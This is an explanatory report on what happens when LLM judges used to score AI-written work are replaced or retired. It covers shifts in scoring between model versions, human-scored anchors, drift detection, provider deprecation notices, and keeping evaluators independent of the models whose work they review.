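| Replacement | Change in average, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
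|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (not clearly different from zero) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Gemma's average score changed little between versions, but its rankings changed the most relative to chance. The new version was much stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Some of the top-ranked proposals would change even if the same judge scored everything twice, but changing the version added 35 percentage points to this turnover for Gemma, 14 for Mistral and 12 for Qwen. Even for Qwen, whose main change was leniency, a straight-line correction explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

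Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and the number of defects it listed distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. The company could therefore drop such a model as a judge but keep it as a critic. Zhang and Yang partly fixed the problem by rewording the prompt, and it didn't occur at all on code reviews, so a test on someone else's task is a poor guide to how a model will score the company's own.

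Giving both versions the same background facts about a proposal barely narrowed the gap between their scores. This suggests that the versions weigh the same information differently, though the facts came from another model and covered few of the flaws that human reviewers found.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use. The company asks three questions in order:

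1. **Can the judge still tell outputs apart?** If more than half the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates known good work from known bad, don't use it.
2. **Has the order changed more than it does when one version scores everything twice?** If so, have the new judge score the old outputs again, or keep the old judge.
3. **Do more than 10% of outputs move across the pass mark?** If the first two tests raise no problem, correct the new scores using the anchors.

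These thresholds were chosen by convention, after much of the data had been seen, so a company should treat them as a starting point. The anchors also have to resemble the real work. Gemma's average shift was 0.30 on the anchors but 0.11 on the wider pool. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the anchors moved across the mark, compared with 33% of the pool, so the anchors understated the change. Correction cut the pool's figure to 19%.

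A larger or newer judge may not be more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax on three sets of paired answers, comparing each model with the next in its series. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable gain, both from Qwen3-1.7B to the 4B version. On the adversarial test LLMBar, this step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons showed a reliable difference. On PandaLM, a broader set, the 32B Qwen judge scored 76.9%, slightly below the 1.7B judge's 77.9%.

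Two judges can be equally accurate and still reach different verdicts. If the old judge alone is right on 20 pairs and the new judge alone is right on another 20, their accuracy is the same even though 40 verdicts have changed. A company replacing a judge should therefore count changed verdicts as well as correct ones.

### Did the judge change, or the work?

These tests depend on the company knowing when its judge changes. If a provider changes the model behind an interface without notice, the company sees only that scores have started to fall.

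*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors that people have already scored to distinguish a change in the outputs from a change in the judge. The current judge scores one anchor after every few ordinary outputs, and software tracks the gap between its score and the human one. If the outputs get worse, ordinary scores fall but the anchors stay the same, so only a change in the judge can change the gap.

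Checking the gap after every new score creates a statistical problem, because an ordinary significance test will eventually raise an alarm by chance. Li uses a running bet instead. The bet starts with 1 unit of money, and each anchor multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*g*<sub>0</sub> − *g*<sub>i</sub>),

where *g*<sub>0</sub> is the average gap at the start, *g*<sub>i</sub> is the latest gap, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *λ* is a stake chosen from earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, each multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the money ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. If the gap has dropped from 0.50 to 0.45 and the stake is 1, each anchor multiplies the money by about 1.05, so it passes 100 after about 95 anchors. One experiment used five scoring criteria and bet on both a rise and a fall in each. These ten bets together have at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false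 alarm.

A second monitor checks for drops in the ordinary scores. If the alarm on the anchors goes off first, or within a set number of outputs after the second monitor's alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. This waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers ordinary scores, which may set off the second monitor first.

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 outputs in which the judge changed at output 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It typically took about 500 outputs to do so, using 200 anchors and scoring one after every fifth output. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

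The harder test kept the same judge model but gave it a stricter prompt, which can make good work look worse. With a delay of 300 outputs, the method correctly attributed the change in scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs the work had also got worse. The method's verdict doesn't show this, so the company has to check the work again after correcting for the judge. Repeating an ordinary test after every score did far worse, raising false alarms in 75% of the answer streams where nothing had changed.

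The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every output. A company that only wants to compare two known versions needs much less. In Sunkavalli's study, having both versions mark 20 essays would have caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

### Notice periods and names that move

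The time available to collect overlapping scores before a model is retired depends on the developer. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but models labelled as previews may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models (*Model deprecations*).

| Model | Notice given | Last day or retirement date |
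|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI gave three months' notice of the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its stated minimum for generally available models. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but its list gives no reason for these two. A company should therefore plan for less time than the policy suggests. It can also check retirement dates automatically through OpenAI's interface, and Anthropic publishes each active model's earliest possible retirement date.

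Anthropic's model retirement dates don't apply on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, which set their own. Sunkavalli's judges all ran on Bedrock, where Sonnet 4 became unavailable during the study.

A dated model name refers to one fixed version, but an alias, or short name, can move to a newer one. When it does, a judge's severity can change suddenly without any change in the company's code. An automatic upgrade to a cloud deployment can have the same effect. According to the third-party tracker *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft began upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement date.

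A model's short name doesn't always keep working after its dated version shuts down. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether "gpt-5-mini" would still work after "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" shut down. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed only the dated versions of GPT-5 for shutdown, but by November it listed the short names too. For a judge, this is safer than having the short name switch to another model, because a failed request is easier to notice than a changed scale.

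### How retirement shrinks the pool

The replacement a developer recommends for a retired model suits someone who wants an application to keep working, but it may not be independent enough to serve as an evaluator. It is usually one of the developer's newest models, which are often the ones writing the code.

Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each write 100 changes a day, and every change needs two reviews. The evaluators are GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open-weight model from a third developer. The company bars models in the author's own series from reviewing its changes, but allows older series from the same developer. All four evaluators may therefore review both authors' changes, and each does 100 reviews.

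OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol to replace both GPT-5 and o3, and Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 to replace Sonnet 4.5. If the company follows this advice, its four evaluators become three, two of which are the authors. Each author can then be evaluated only by the other author and the open-weight model. The open-weight model must therefore review all 200 changes, and if its cap is below 200, no complete assignment exists. Without an open-weight model, every change would get only one review, and the two authors would review only each other.

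A company that buys only from OpenAI would have no evaluators left outside the author's model family. The recommended replacements for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano are GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, so Sol's work would be evaluated by Sol and its closest relatives. A stricter exclusion rule removes more evaluators at first but makes retirement less disruptive. If the company in the example had barred every evaluator from the author's developer, Sol would have had two permitted evaluators both before and after the retirements, and Sonnet's would have fallen only from three to two.

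The recommended replacement for an evaluator can also change while a company is preparing to switch. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that had already compared its GPT-5 judge with GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to decide whether to repeat the comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol. Before the old evaluator is retired, the company should check any replacement against its exclusion rules and solve the assignment again.

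### Fixed versions, open weights and planned overlap

Requesting a fixed version of the judge is the simplest precaution, and there is little reason not to do it. This prevents the judge from changing when the provider assigns the same model name to a newer version, but it doesn't postpone retirement. The provider can also change the software that runs the model, which may alter the judge's behaviour, so the company still needs to score a few anchors regularly.

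A company can keep using an open-weight evaluator after its developer retires it, provided that the company has a copy of the weights and can run it. Renting the model from a host is less dependable because the host may stop offering it. DigitalOcean, for example, retires models on its platform and returns a "not found" error to later requests. An open-weight model isn't necessarily a worse judge than a closed one. In Sunkavalli's study, Llama 4 Maverick's marks correlated with human marks at 0.53, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

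A judge whose weights never change can still become less accurate as the models it judges improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to choose the correct one of two answers written by the same model. They used three base models, three training methods, and answers from an older and a newer group of models. On difficult maths questions, the older group was right 17–26% of the time and the newer group 42–50%. Every judge trained on the older group's answers did worse on the newer group's answers.

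The difficulty of the newer answers is at most part of the reason the old judges did worse on them, because judges trained on the newer answers did better in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. These new judges also judged the older answers about as well as the old judges did, and sometimes better. For two of the three base models, training an old judge further on newer answers worked nearly as well as starting again. Both methods produce a new version with its own severity, so the company has to compare it with the old one on anchors. Singh and colleagues also found that nearly all the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, which is a reason to test judges on new questions.

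Companies that fine-tune a judge on OpenAI's platform have less control over this cycle. A fine-tuned judge shuts down along with its base model, and customers cannot train new ones through the self-serve service after 6 January 2027. Retraining a judge as the models it evaluates improve will then require an open-weight base or another provider.

Planned overlap is the only one of these remedies that makes old and new scores comparable. Having two judges score 50 anchors takes only 100 calls, a tenth of a day's reviews at the company with five coding models. This is best done as soon as a likely successor appears, rather than when the retirement notice arrives, because the company may reject the first candidate. The comparison should use the settings the new judge will have. Anthropic's newer models, for instance, accept only the default temperature, the setting that controls randomness,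 so a company that ran its old judge at temperature 0 can't do the same with one of these as the successor. In Sunkavalli's study, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved average marks by at most 9 points in 1,000 but made repeated marks vary more.

Keeping the same anchors through several replacements prevents errors from building up. If the company saves each judge's scores, it can compare the fifth judge directly with the first, and the standard error stays around 0.14. With a fresh set of 50 anchors at each change, the error after four changes would be 0.14 × √4, or 0.28. But old anchors can end up in training data. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, the new Qwen judge recognised 29% of the proposals and the old one 12%. Replacing a few anchors at a time, while the current judge is still available to score the new ones, keeps most of the direct link between judges.

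The company can also use an open-weight judge, from a family that writes none of its code, to score the anchors and a sample of each month's outputs. This judge doesn't need to be the best. The company could use its scores to check whether the work changed when the main judge's averages did, and the judge would still be available when the next retirement notice arrives. If its accuracy on known mistakes starts to fall, the company can add a newer open-weight judge and run both for a while, with no developer's deadline to meet.
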